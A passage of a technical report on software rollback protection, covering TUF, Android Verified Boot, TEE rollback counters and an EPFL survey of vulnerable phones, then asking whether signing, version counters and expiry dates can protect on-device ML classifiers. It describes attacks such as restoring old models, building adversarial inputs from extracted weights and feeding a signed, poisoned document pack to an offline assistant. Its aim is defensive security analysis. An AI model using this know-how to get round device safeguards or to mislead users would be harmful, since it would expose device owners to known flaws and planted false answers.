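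Every one of these files has a version number and an expiry date. After bringing its root file up to date, the device goes through the following checks, stopping if any of them fails:

1. It downloads the timestamp file. A version number lower than the stored one indicates a rollback attack, and a past expiry date indicates a freeze attack.
2. It downloads the snapshot file and confirms that this is the one the timestamp file identifies. It also confirms that no targets file has a lower version number than before or has disappeared from the list.
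3. It downloads the targets file and confirms that its version number matches the snapshot file. This prevents an attacker from mixing files from different dates.
4. It downloads the software and compares it with the hash in the targets file.

An attacker who controls the connection can still block the update. TUF only ensures that the device detects this, and leaves the response to the software that uses TUF. The expiry dates on TUF's signed files determine how soon the device detects the block. If a timestamp file is valid for one day, an attacker can pass off an old one as current for at most a day, but if it is valid for a year, the block may go undetected for months. With short expiry dates, the vendor must keep signing new files even when there is no new software.

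Version numbers also give attackers a way to block updates. In a fast-forward attack, someone who has obtained some of the vendor's keys publishes files with extremely high version numbers, so devices reject every genuine update as a rollback. To recover, the vendor replaces the keys for the timestamp and snapshot files. Devices then delete their stored copies of those files and accept lower version numbers. The vendor must approve the replacement with its root keys, which it should keep offline.

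Even a sound design can fail because of a programming mistake. Cybersecurity Help, a site that tracks software flaws, reports that early versions of TUF for the Go programming language did not check correctly for rollback in files other than the root file, so an attacker could make them install old software.

TUF is designed to protect against attackers on the network or on a download server. It requires the device to store the files it last accepted, but allows them to be stored where the device's owner can change them. An owner or intruder with full control of a phone could restore older copies of those files, or bypass the updater and replace the software directly. Stopping them requires a record outside their control.

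### Android's rule against older apps

Every Android app has a version code, a whole number that its developer raises with each release. According to Android's *How app updates work*, an update must have a version code at least as high as the installed app's. It must also have the same signing certificate, or proof that the developer changed certificates. Anyone who wants an older version must first uninstall the app, which erases its data.

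This rule stops a network attacker from installing an old version on a phone, as in the QQ Browser case. The owner can still install an old version by first uninstalling the app, which deletes its data, because Android only compares the new file with the installed app. The rule also accepts equal version codes, so if a developer distributed two different builds with the same code outside Google Play, either could replace the other. Google Play prevents this by rejecting a version code that the developer has already used.

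Preinstalled apps are a special case because the system image always contains their factory version. Until May 2023, a flaw let someone with access to Android's developer tools install an even older version. Rahman (2026), in *Android Update Fixes Vulnerability that Let System Apps Be Downgraded*, gives the example of Samsung's text-to-speech app. Samsung had fixed a serious flaw in the app in 2019, but an attacker could still exploit it by installing an earlier version. Android now refuses anything older than the factory version, but the factory version itself remains available and may be very out of date on a phone that is several years old.

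### Verified Boot and the rollback index

Android Verified Boot checks the operating system and its version each time the phone starts. Android's *Use Verified Boot* explains why the version check is needed. An intruder may find a flaw that gives them control of the phone only until the next restart. If they can use that time to install an older version of Android with a worse flaw, they may gain permanent control and can then switch off updates.

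Each system image therefore contains one or more numbers called rollback indexes, which the maker signs along with the rest of the image. The phone keeps the highest indexes so far in tamper-evident storage and does not start an image with any index lower than the corresponding stored one.

Many phones have two slots for the operating system, so that an update can go into one while the phone runs from the other. An update then works as follows, using example numbers from Android's documentation for Verified Boot:

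1. The phone runs from slot A, whose image has the indexes 42 and 101. The stored indexes are also 42 and 101.
2. The update goes into slot B, with the indexes 43 and 103. The phone restarts from slot B but leaves the stored indexes unchanged.
3. If the new system does not work, the phone returns to slot A, which still passes the check.
4. If the new system works, the phone marks slot B as successful. At the next restart it raises the stored indexes to 43 and 103, and from then on it refuses the image in slot A.

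The protection depends on the maker. If the maker sets no index, every image gets the default value of 0, so none is lower than the stored value and the phone accepts any version with a valid signature. The documentation recommends raising the index regularly. One of its examples uses the date of the security patch level as the index, so nobody has to remember to raise it.

An owner can get around the index by unlocking the phone's boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Unlocking erases all user data and resets the stored indexes to zero. An unlocked phone does not have to enforce the index, and it shows a warning for at least ten seconds at every start. The erased data and the warning make it difficult for an intruder to roll back a phone secretly, while owners keep control of their phones if the maker allows unlocking.

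Android's *Device Integrity* rules require rollback protection for the sections of storage (partitions) that hold the Android system. The requirement applies to phones that launched with Android 9 or later, according to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*. The rules only recommended it for other components with their own firmware.

### Counters for trusted applications

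A phone's trusted execution environment (TEE) runs small signed programs, called trusted applications, for sensitive tasks such as checking PINs and fingerprints, managing encryption keys and unlocking copy-protected video. Although these programs run in isolation, most phones store their files in Android's ordinary file system and load them when needed. Someone with full control of Android can therefore try to substitute an old file, and the TEE has to detect that it is old.

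Busch, Mao and Payer (2024), in *Spill the TeA*, describe how OP-TEE, an open-source TEE, does this:

1. An Android app requests a trusted application, and a helper program passes the file to the TEE's loader.
2. The loader checks the signature. The signed part of the file includes the program's identity and version number.
3. The loader looks up the highest version of this program that it has accepted so far. To protect this record, it uses a replay-protected memory block, a part of the phone's storage chip that shares a secret key with the loader and counts every write. Android does not know the key, so it can neither forge the record nor pass off an old copy as current.
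4. If the file's version is lower than the record, the loader refuses it. If the versions are equal, the loader accepts the file. If the file's version is higher, the loader accepts it and raises the record.

This record is the rollback counter. Each program has its own, because the chip maker, the phone maker and outside companies all supply trusted applications and update them at different times.

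The counter blocks a flawed version only if the developer gives the corrected program a higher number and the phone loads that program at least once. If the developer leaves the number unchanged, the loader treats the flawed and corrected files as equally new. A phone that has never received the fix can also still load the flawed version, because its counter has not risen.

### The price of raising a counter

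Once a phone's counter reaches 8, the phone cannot go back to version 7, even if version 8 crashes. *MID-030*, firmware guidance from the American research non-profit MITRE, compares two ways of deciding when to raise the counter.

A device can raise the minimum version it accepts automatically, as soon as new firmware has passed its security checks and started. This leaves attackers no time to restore the old version, but it also prevents users from returning to the last working copy if the new firmware is faulty. Alternatively, the device can wait for a signed command that the vendor's server sends once the vendor is satisfied with the release. Until the command arrives, both the user and an attacker can restore the old version. An attacker might also block the command, and a device designed to wait for it might then never start working.

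Verified Boot waits for a successful start before it blocks older versions, so a phone can still go back if an update leaves it unable to run. This does not help with a fault that appears a week later, such as a battery that drains too quickly. By then the vendor can only go back by publishing the old code again under a higher version number. That release has to be built and tested, reaches phones with the usual delays, and brings back every flaw in the old code.

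MITRE warns that an attacker who can raise the counter could make a device unusable, since it would then refuse all existing firmware. It advises designers to consider whether rollback protection suits their product. Vendors can reduce the risk of being stuck with a faulty release by raising the counter only when an old version has a serious flaw. But attackers can then infer from each increase that at least one of the versions it blocks has such a flaw.

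### Unused counters in 2017

Beniamini (2017), of Google's security research team Project Zero, examined the two main TEEs on Android phones at the time, Qualcomm's QSEE and Trustonic's Kinibi. He showed that an attacker could still load old versions of trusted applications with known flaws after the vendor had fixed those flaws. According to Busch and colleagues' summary of his findings, phones did not use rollback counters.

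Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion that year from tests on the Nexus 5, Nexus 6, Galaxy S7 and Huawei Mate 9, all of which accepted outdated trusted applications. The Nexus 5 even accepted older versions of the TEE's operating system and the boot loader. Qualcomm's format already had a field for a version number, but most of the files the researchers examined had it set to 0.

The phone makers gave Chen and colleagues several reasons for not fixing the problem. Repairing old devices would take too many resources. An attacker also needs other flaws to make use of a rollback, so a maker could concentrate on fixing those. And some users want to downgrade parts of their system, which rollback allows. The second reason is weak, because rollback can bring back flaws that a maker has already fixed and believes are gone.

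Both companies covered by Beniamini's work had a way to fix the problem, and Trustonic soon added more protection. According to Quarkslab's *A Deep Dive into Samsung's TrustZone (Part 3)*, it introduced protection based on a version counter in Kinibi 400. Samsung told Chen and colleagues that it supported a fix from the Galaxy S8 onwards. Nobody systematically checked whether phone makers were using these counters until several years later.

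### The EPFL study

In a 2024 study, Busch, Mao and Payer of the Swiss university EPFL collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together sold more than 65% of Android phones. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 different trusted applications. The researchers read the counter in each copy and tracked how it changed between firmware versions.

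They then searched conference talks, company blogs and security bulletins for known flaws in these programs. They confirmed 37, which affected 2,582 of the copies. A phone would refuse a flawed version only if the counter had increased after the fix. Otherwise, an attacker could still load that version on a fully updated phone.

Only 190 of the 35,541 copies came with a counter increase, and only 22 of those increases blocked a version with a known flaw. On the newest firmware, 265 vulnerable versions remained loadable, and 29 of the 51 phone models accepted at least one of them. The platform figures in the paper add up to more than 265, so the number of models is the safer figure to compare. Broken down by maker, the results are:

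| Maker | Phone models | Counter increases | Models that still accept a known vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 22 | 190 | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Oppo | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Vivo | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Transsion | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Samsung was the only maker that raised any counters, although it seems to do worst in the last column. Busch and colleagues knew of no flaw in the trusted applications for 16 of the 29 models from other makers, so they had nothing to count for those. The other 13 all still accepted a vulnerable version. The researchers also loaded programs from the earliest firmware they had onto a Xiaomi Redmi Note 11, one of the 16 models without known flaws, and it accepted every one they tried.

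Makers of Xiaomi and Transsion phones with MediaTek chips that ran the BeanPod trusted execution environment (TEE) could not have made them refuse old versions of its programs, because BeanPod's program format had no version counter. The Kinibi TEE had a counter, but Oppo and Vivo never raised it.

When Samsung raised a counter against a known flaw, it did so an average of 99 days after the public advisory. This average excludes flaws for which the counter never rose, so it doesn't measure how long a typical vulnerable version stays usable. The delay also varied widely between phones. On older Samsung phones with Kinibi, it averaged 0 days because the increase tended to come before the advisory. On phones with TEEGRIS, Samsung's own TEE, it averaged 58 days with MediaTek chips and 245 days with Samsung's Exynos chips.

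The researchers confirmed on real phones what they had found in the files. A Galaxy S10 with firmware from January 2023 loaded seven vulnerable programs but refused an eighth, whose counter Samsung had raised, so the mechanism worked when Samsung used it. A Galaxy S9 loaded all five vulnerable programs they tried, although Samsung had said in 2017 that it supported a fix starting with the S8, an earlier phone. A Redmi 9A loaded all nine, including one that its own firmware had never contained. The researchers then took control of an outdated program on both the S10 and the Redmi 9A.

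Removing a program from the firmware gave no protection either. Xiaomi dropped a video-decoding program from the Redmi Note 11S in mid-2022, but the phone would still load the vulnerable version from 2021. The same was true of two programs that had appeared only in the first firmware of some Galaxy S21 phones. To block a program it no longer ships, a maker would have to raise the counter or revoke the program some other way.

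The proportion of vulnerable models, 29 of 51, can't be applied to all Android phones, because the researchers added some models that earlier security audits had covered, which made known flaws more likely. But they must also have missed some flaws, since nobody keeps a complete list of those in trusted applications. They tested only four phones directly. Makers might have blocked old versions by changing the signing key instead, but only eight of the 35,541 copies showed signs of this.

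All these attacks require full control of Android to begin with, which limits them to owners and intruders.

The study did not include Google's phones. Older Google phones did not use the counters, so that owners could install any earlier firmware. Starting with the Pixel 6, Google made trusted applications part of the signed firmware image, and the TEE can no longer load them separately. This prevents an attacker from swapping a single trusted application, but it also prevents other companies from adding their own.

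### What a higher counter reveals

Anyone who downloads the firmware can see the counter. If a maker raises it only after finding a serious flaw, an increase shows attackers which program to compare with its previous version. This mainly endangers phones that run the same code but have not received the higher counter.

Busch and colleagues found such a case at Samsung. In 2020, Samsung fixed a critical flaw in Widevine, Google's system for copy-protected video, and raised the program's counter on the Galaxy A10. It never raised the counter on the Galaxy S10, A40 or S20, whose Widevine programs came from the same code. Attackers could therefore learn of the flaw from the increase on the cheaper phone and exploit it on the more expensive ones, even after those phones had received the fix.

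An increase can give this hint before the maker has said anything publicly. The researchers compared the dates for four critical Samsung flaws. The counter increase came about one month before the advisory for a flaw in Widevine, and three months before it for a flaw in a program that manages encryption keys. For the other two flaws, the increase came two months and 17 months after the advisory. Raising the counter first is the right order for the phone concerned, because it blocks rollback to the flawed version before attackers learn of the flaw. It is a problem only if the maker leaves out other phones with the same program.

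One maker's counter increase could also reveal a flaw in another maker's phones. MediaTek supplies 14 trusted applications that Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi all use, some on Kinibi and some on BeanPod. If Oppo raised a counter on a Kinibi phone, it might reveal a flaw on a Xiaomi phone with BeanPod, which had no counter. The researchers found no clear case of this, and they do not report that any attacker has used a counter increase to find a flaw. They expect the problem to grow as more makers start using counters without coordinating.

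Makers can avoid giving attackers this hint in two ways. They can raise the counter on every affected product before publishing the flaw, which requires knowing where all the copies of a program are. Or they can raise counters on a regular schedule, whether or not there is a flaw, so that an increase doesn't indicate one. Busch and colleagues also suggest that makers state in their advisories whether they have blocked the old version, because customers currently have no practical way to find out.

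### Samsung's newer phones

Samsung now raises these counters regularly. On the Galaxy S21 and S22, the researchers found that it typically did so with every other firmware update. They concluded that the newest models protected most trusted applications from rollback, although a few programs still had no counter.

When the researchers reported the vulnerable phones, Samsung replied that it applied rollback prevention to models released after the Galaxy S22. The change had required a very large update, including to its internal infrastructure, and Samsung could not bring it to the phones in the report. Several of those phones were still receiving security updates, but owners who installed every update remained exposed because only newer models had the protection. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied when the paper appeared.

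### The 2025 congress talk

In December 2025, the same three researchers, speaking as 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp, presented *Not To Be Trusted* at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. They demonstrated an attack on a fully updated Xiaomi phone from the Redmi Note 11 series. The attack started from a flaw with a 2023 identification number, which MediaTek had already fixed. The phone's current firmware contained the corrected program, but the phone still accepted the old one.

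From there they gained control of the most privileged level of the phone's software and made the phone accept any PIN. The missing counter was only the first of several weaknesses they used, so the talk shows what an attacker can do by combining a rollback with other flaws. The researchers attacked only one phone and did no new survey of the market, but they said that on most devices, an attacker who controls Android's kernel can choose among several known flaws to break into a trusted application.

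Between 2017 and 2025, rollback counters went from almost unused to routine on one large maker's newer phones. Google removed the need for them on its own phones by another method. *A Fiasco in Android TEEs*, the talk slides by Philipp, 0ddc0de and gannimo, lists the Redmi 15C and the POCO C85 among the new phones Xiaomi was still selling with BeanPod in September 2025. Xiaomi is replacing BeanPod with its own TEE, MITEE. The switch will help only if MITEE has a rollback counter and Xiaomi raises it, and people who already own BeanPod phones may keep using them for years.

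## Whether rollback protection carries over to models

A vendor can sign and number a classifier just as it signs and numbers a trusted application. It could then raise a rollback counter with every release, so that phones refuse all earlier models. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A component that the attacker cannot alter checks the version of every model before the device loads it.
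2. Model versions have an order, and a later version is safer than an earlier one.
3. The vendor will never need an old version again.
4. The attacker does not control the device.
5. Once devices refuse an old version, it is of no further use to an attacker.

If all five conditions held, refusing old versions would protect a model's users as well as it protects users of other software. Ordinary software does not fully meet them either, because vendors sometimes undo a release and owners control their own phones, but models fall further short.

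### Who checks the model before it loads

A loader inside the TEE compares a trusted application's version with the counter before running it. Most models are data files that an ordinary app opens and reads, with no such loader.

Agyemang and colleagues inspected code for Apple's system models and found no checksum or signature on the weight files, and no integrity check by Core ML, Apple's framework for running models. That left only the seal on the system volume, which the phone verifies at startup, to protect the weights. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, they made the volume writable with one command and edited the weights. A restart restored the seal and the original predictions, so an intruder who does not also control the startup process would have to repeat the change after every restart.

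The seal prevents the rollback of a single model too, because replacing a file with an older version would break the seal just as editing it would. But the seal covers only the system volume, and Apple also downloads some models to a location outside that volume. An intruder with full privileges on an ordinary iPhone can write to unsealed locations. Agyemang and colleagues did not try to replace a downloaded model with an older one, so another check might still prevent this.

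The protection a model gets without any effort by its vendor therefore depends on its location:

| Location of the model | What prevents someone from restoring an older one |
|---|---|
| System image | The rollback protection of the whole operating system |
| Android app package | Android's refusal to install a lower version of the app over a newer one |
| File that an app or service downloads separately | Only a check that the vendor adds |

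Downloading models separately allows the fastest rotation but has the least built-in protection against rollback. SafetyCore downloads its model this way, and nobody has published a test of whether it would accept an older version.

A vendor can write the check into its own app, which would store the highest model version it has used and refuse anything lower. An intruder with full control of the phone could edit that number, so a stronger design would have the TEE keep the record. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, protects a model this way. Its TEE saves the model to disk with a hash that summarises every input so far, and stores the latest hash separately. The TEE stops if the two hashes differ, as they would with an older copy of the model. On a phone, the TEE would also have to run the classifier, because if it only checked the file and handed the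 weights to an ordinary app, the intruder could alter them in the app's memory.

Checking versions is pointless unless the phone also checks signatures, because an intruder who can change a model's predictions by editing 16 bytes of its weight file doesn't need an old model. Once the phone requires the vendor's signature, the intruder's obvious alternative is to install an old signed model.

### What model signing covers

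The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. In June it formalised the signature format as OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. The process has four steps:

1. The publisher calculates a hash of each file in the model, such as the weights and the configuration.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs it.
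3. The recipient checks that the signature comes from a publisher they trust.
4. The recipient recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) also describe an optional section for extra details and hope to add the model's version later. They describe no rule on version order and no expiry date. The instructions for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) likewise show no way to require a minimum version or a maximum age. If a vendor signs version 6 and later version 7, both pass the signature check.

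With one signing method, the software also records each signature in a public log that only accepts additions, which helps publishers notice signatures that someone else has made in their name. The log does not help a phone reject an old model, because the old model's signature stays in the log and the software only checks that it is there.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose contributors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, takes a broader view in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). The paper describes three kinds of signed claim: that a file is unchanged, that a certain process produced it, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. It does not require version order, freshness or expiry either. The short-lived certificates it discusses limit how long someone can use a stolen key to sign new files, but they do not make a signed model expire.

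Vendors could build on the CoSAI paper, however. It recommends checking the signature right before loading the model into memory, which few phone apps are known to do. Recipients can also add their own rules, such as a ban on a risky file format, and one of these rules could set a minimum version. A publisher could sign the model's version number as a property, but a phone with version 6 would still need some other way to learn that version 7 exists.

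These omissions make sense for the standards' intended users. Someone who downloads a model from a public collection wants to know that it is the publisher's file, and may want an old version on purpose, for example to repeat an experiment. In their conference slides, *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues call signing a first step that gives "a basic notion of integrity".

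One proposal does put the version and date in the signed record. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, describes signing a model's weights and each of its answers. The draft has no rule that a newer version replaces an older one, and checking the weights against a list of approved versions is optional. It recommends rejecting answers whose timestamp is off by more than 300 seconds. This guards against replay of old answers, but an old model can still produce a new answer with a current timestamp.

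*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports tests of nine attacks on the update process of an offline question-answering assistant. The assistant ran on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and was updated with signed packs of documents. A check of signatures and hashes alone accepted six of the attacks. A fuller check rejected those six by also requiring a rising sequence number, a current expiry date, a signing key that the publisher had not revoked and compatibility with the installed software. Checking an ordinary pack's signature and hashes took about 4.5 milliseconds, so even a weak device could do it at every update. The tests used documents, not model weights, but a rule on sequence numbers works the same way for either.

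Even their fuller check had a mistake at first. It checked a pack's signature against any trusted key but checked only the key named in the pack for revocation, so it accepted a pack signed with a revoked key if the pack named the current one.

A signature also has to cover the file the device runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 popular collections of compressed language models. Signing usually covers the original weights, but people run a compressed file that someone else made from them. None of the 198 collections recorded the software environment used for compression, so outsiders could not reproduce the files from the published details. A phone vendor that compresses its own classifier can avoid this problem by giving the final file a version number and signing it.

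Someone then has to enforce the check. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking those signatures on download is still a manual step.

### Whether a newer model is safer

In ordinary software, version 7 might fix a flaw in version 6, and the vendor can explain exactly what the fix changes. A rotated model has different but not necessarily fewer weaknesses, and it is safer mainly because attackers have had less time to study it.

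Release order only roughly indicates which models attackers have broken. Suppose an attacker has time to break only some releases, and has broken versions 5 and 8 but not 6 or 7. A phone whose rollback counter is at 8 would run the broken version 8 and reject versions 6 and 7.

A newer model can also perform worse. Apple ships two SMS filters for Brazilian Portuguese. Agyemang and colleagues found that the one in an older format classified 85% of their test messages correctly, compared with 55% for the main one. They used only 20 messages, and they suspect a fault in how the main model turns words into numbers. Still, a rule of always using the newer design would have selected the less accurate filter.

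Feretzakis and Papaspyridis deliberately produced a more extreme case. They chose 30 questions that their assistant had answered correctly and created a newer pack with false passages about each. The pack had a valid signature and passed every check, including the one for freshness. The assistant then got all 30 wrong, and in 14 cases it gave the planted false answer.

A model's version number gives little information about such changes. Many software developers raise the first digit of a version number when an update may break programs that depend on the software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that trained models have no equivalent, so the version does not show whether a model will still behave as expected on a particular kind of input. In an old but well-known example they cite, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers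 fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and developers could not select the earlier version.

Cesarano and Monperrus also describe hidden dependencies between a model and the files around it. Apple's US-English SMS filter, for instance, labels a message as promotional only if its score reaches 0.85, a threshold the phone stores in a separate file. An intruder who restored an old threshold alongside a new model would create a combination that Apple may never have tested. A vendor can prevent this by giving the whole set of files one version number and signing them together.

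A version label may not identify the weights. Agyemang and colleagues found three Apple TV models that had the same weights as their counterparts on other Apple devices but different internal build codes. Eleven of the files they collected, which are copies of three models, let the device retrain the model. After retraining, the vendor's version number no longer identifies the weights, and a signature on the original file no longer matches them.

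A vendor can still number its releases and have phones enforce the order. But a single minimum version is a crude control for models, and a vendor that knows which versions attackers have broken would do better to list those versions individually.

### Undoing a bad release

Suppose version 8 of an image filter starts blurring beach photographs. In ordinary software, a programmer might correct only the faulty line, but nobody can do that with millions of weights. The vendor can retrain the model, which takes time and may cause new errors, or go back to version 7. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis accordingly list "version rollback only" as the way to revoke a full set of model weights. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026), a paper on filtering network traffic on small devices, says that model updates must be versioned, tested on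 the device and reversible.

The vendor also has to keep the old file. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that two training runs with the same procedure produce different weights, so a vendor that deleted version 7 could not recreate it exactly.

With the rollback counter at 8, the vendor would have to republish the old weights as version 9. This is easier than with ordinary software, because the vendor does not have to rebuild anything. If the phone still has the old weights, the vendor only needs to send a new signed list.

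Rolling back to old weights makes old attacks work again, but this is less of a risk when the vendor rotates models often. Suppose attackers need 30 days to break a model, and the vendor discovers a fault in version 8 three days after releasing it. Under weekly rotation, version 7 is then ten days old and should remain unbroken for another 20. Under quarterly rotation, it is about 93 days old, and attackers have had a working attack for about two months.

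A vendor could avoid reusing old weights by training two models for every release and keeping one in reserve. If the released model proved faulty, the vendor would ship the reserve model, which no attacker had seen. This would double the training and testing, and a fault caused by the training data might appear in both models.

Another option is to delay raising the counter. Verified Boot waits until a new system has started successfully, but that test is of little use for a classifier, because a filter that misses twice as many scams still starts normally. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that ordinary software tends to fail with an error message, while AI systems keep producing plausible results. The vendor might need weeks of complaints to notice the problem, especially if the phone keeps the filter's results private, and during those weeks an intruder could restore the old model.

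### Authorised rollback in REBOUND

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this conflict for cloud software. Earlier systems that protect stored data with a hardware counter treat every return to an old version as an attack. The paper's system, REBOUND, allows rollbacks requested by an authorised person and blocks all others.

Every change goes through a trusted program, the reference monitor, which runs in isolation from the rest of the machine. The monitor keeps a catalogue of versions, a register of saved recovery points and a log of who did what, and it only adds to these records. After each change, it hashes all three together, raises the hardware counter and seals the hash together with the counter's new value.

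The following example shows how this works for a model:

1. The vendor has released models 6, 7 and 8, and the counter stands at 8.
2. The vendor learns that attackers have broken model 6 and withdraws it. The monitor adds a permanent mark, or "tombstone", against model 6 and raises the counter to 9.
3. Model 8 turns out to be faulty, and the vendor asks to return to model 7. The monitor finds model 7 in the catalogue, confirms that it has no tombstone and records it as a new state that reuses old content. The counter rises to 10.
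4. An attacker restores a copy of the device's storage from when the counter stood at 7. It contains the same model 7 that the device is now running, but the device rejects it because the counter no longer matches.
5. The attacker asks for model 6 and presents an old catalogue from before its withdrawal. That fails too, because the monitor accepts only the catalogue that matches the latest seal.

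The counter never decreases, even when the model is rolled back to an earlier version. In tests on three software projects, rollbacks took about 20 seconds, and REBOUND accounted for less than one second of that. The system records who orders a rollback but does not prevent an authorised person from ordering a harmful one. Burke and colleagues leave the rules on who may authorise a rollback to the organisation using the system.

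On a phone, the reference monitor would need to run in the TEE, where app vendors generally cannot install programs without the phone maker's cooperation. It would also need a counter, which many phones already have for trusted applications, although their makers do not always use it. Apps would have to call the monitor whenever they changed or loaded a model. Burke and colleagues accept that applications need modification, but a vendor whose app runs on hundreds of different phones would find this much harder than a company that controls its own servers.

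Authorisation is the most awkward part. In the cloud, an administrator connects to the monitor and gives the order. A phone would have to accept a signed order from the vendor. An intruder could save an order to return to model 7 and replay it months later, when the phone was running model 12, so each order would need its own number. If the classifier is meant to restrain the phone's owner, the owner could not be allowed to give such orders, even though owners are normally in charge of their phones.

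A phone could get most of the benefit from a much simpler scheme, in which the vendor signs a short list of permitted models and gives each new list a higher number. The phone's counter would store the list's number, so the models themselves would not need to be numbered in order.

| List number | Permitted model | Reason for the new list |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8 | Regular release |
| 12 | 7 | Model 8 blurs too many photographs |
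| 13 | 9 | Corrected model |

A phone that has accepted signed list 12 refuses list 11, so nobody can use the old list to bring back the faulty model 8. The Update Framework already allows this, because it numbers its signed lists separately from the software they describe. The scheme lacks REBOUND's log, but the log would be less useful on a phone because few people would audit it. The scheme also can't help a phone that never receives list 12.

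### When the attacker owns the phone

REBOUND assumes a hostile cloud operator who controls the machine's storage and the software that manages its virtual machines. A phone's owner is in a similar position, so rollback protection could in principle work even on a device the attacker controls. In the cloud, however, the protected area can hold the entire application, while a phone's protected area (its TEE) normally runs only small programs. The app that uses the classifier's answer runs outside the TEE, where the owner may be able to change it.

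A device owner might not need to restore an old model, because they could alter the app to ignore the classifier or replace its answer. A rollback counter helps only if restoring the old model is easier than altering the app.

### What a refused model is still good for

If no phone will run version 6 of an ordinary program, an attack on a flaw found only in that version is useless. But an extracted model remains useful to an attacker even after phones stop running it, because the attacker can still use it to build adversarial examples and send them to phones that run a newer model.

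In Nasr and colleagues' figures for file types, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the original model and 35% against a retrained one. An attacker who restored the old model would therefore gain about 55 percentage points, which rollback protection would prevent. The remaining 35% comes from attacks that transfer to the retrained model, which no counter can prevent. The gain from rollback would be smaller for an attacker with several old models, since attacks built on all of them transfer better.

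The same file may also remain in use on other devices. Agyemang and colleagues found that 51 of the 100 model bundles on Apple TV were byte-for-byte identical to copies in Apple's other system software. If Apple replaced one of those models only on iPhones, an attack on the old one could still work on an Apple TV, and a rollback counter on the phone would not prevent it.

### Three cases

Suppose a stranger alters an explicit picture to get past version 6 of an image filter, but the victim's phone now runs version 7. The stranger cannot reinstall version 6 by sending a message, so the picture gets through only if the attack also works on version 7. A rollback counter does not prevent that, and it does not help a phone that never received version 7. Rotation is most useful against senders like this one, who are also the attackers least able to roll a phone back.

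An intruder on the same phone could restore version 6, and a counter could stop them. But someone with that much access could probably switch off the filter or read the victim's messages directly. Rollback would appeal mainly to an intruder who wanted the filter to look as if it was still working.

The second case is a bank app that compares a customer's face with an identity document, running on a fraudster's phone. The fraudster has an altered photograph that fools version 6 of the face model. When the bank releases version 7, the fraudster can keep the old app, reinstall it or make the new app load the old model file. If the app records the highest model version it has loaded, the fraudster can erase that record by deleting the app's data.

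Moving the model and its counter into the TEE would close those routes, but the fraudster could still feed the app a false camera image or change the result before it reached the bank. The TEE would have to sign the result, and the bank's server would have to check the signature. Even then, the fraudster would also have a phone with version 7 and could start working on a new attack the day it came out, so rotation only adds to the fraudster's work.

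The third case is the offline wildlife camera, which a ranger updates from a memory card every six months. A poacher might insert a card with an old model that is known to miss people. A signature check alone would accept this model because the maker's signature is genuine. Requiring a rising sequence number would block the old model, though the poacher could still cover the lens. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's test suggests that this check would add very little overhead on the camera.

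Expiry dates work badly on such a camera. A signed list valid for 30 days would be out of date for about five months of every six. If the camera then stopped classifying, it would be useless most of the time, and if it carried on, the expiry date would achieve little. A list valid for seven months would last between the ranger's visits but let an old model pass as current for just as long. The camera would also have to rely on its own clock, as the device in the Raspberry Pi study did. If a flat battery reset the clock to an earlier date, an expired list could appear valid again.

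Undoing a release is just as slow, because a faulty model stays in place until the ranger returns. The maker could put labelled test photographs on each card and have the camera try the new model on them before raising the counter. If the model failed, the camera would keep the old one.

The table compares how well each protection works on its own against all three kinds of attacker, assuming that the counter is out of the attacker's reach and that the TEE checks the vendor's signature.

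| Attacker | Rollback counter | Signed metadata with an expiry date | Loading and running the model in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Stops nothing, because a sender cannot change the recipient's model | Stops nothing unless the sender also controls the recipient's connection; then it limits how long they can hide an update | Does not stop a crafted input, but makes it harder to extract the model and build one |
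| Owner | Stops the phone from returning to an old model after an update, but not the owner from refusing the update or changing the app | Reveals that the phone is out of date, unless the owner changes the clock or the app | Stops edited weights, but not an old signed model, a false camera image or a changed result |
| Intruder | Stops the return of an old signed model, but not the blocking of the next update | Reveals blocked updates until the intruder changes the updater or the clock | Stops edited weights, but not an old signed model or an attack on a flaw in the TEE |

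## Expiry dates, minimum versions and refusing outdated models

Rollback counters cannot help phones that never received a newer model. A vendor that wants to deal with old models already in use has four main options:

| Measure | What enforces it | Works offline? | Effect on a device that cannot update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date in the model | The app or service that loads the model | Yes, if the device's clock is right | The classifier stops working |
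| Minimum model version | The vendor's server | No | The server rejects the classifier's results |
| Forced app update | The app, or a server the app depends on | Only once the app knows the new minimum | The whole app stops working |
| Server fallback | The vendor's server, which runs the classifier itself | No | The feature continues, but the user's data leaves the device |

The vendor has to build an expiry date into the model before release, because it can't add one later to a phone that no longer takes updates. It can set a new minimum version on its server overnight, but this only affects apps that need the server. SafetyCore's results, for example, never reach Google, so Google could not reject results from an outdated model.

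### What an expiry date does to the fleet

An expiry date disables outdated classifiers without updating them, so the affected phones have no classifier. In the example fleet from earlier, 10% of devices never update, the others check every 14 days on average, and attackers need 30 days to break each version. The table shows the effect of different expiry dates under weekly rotation.

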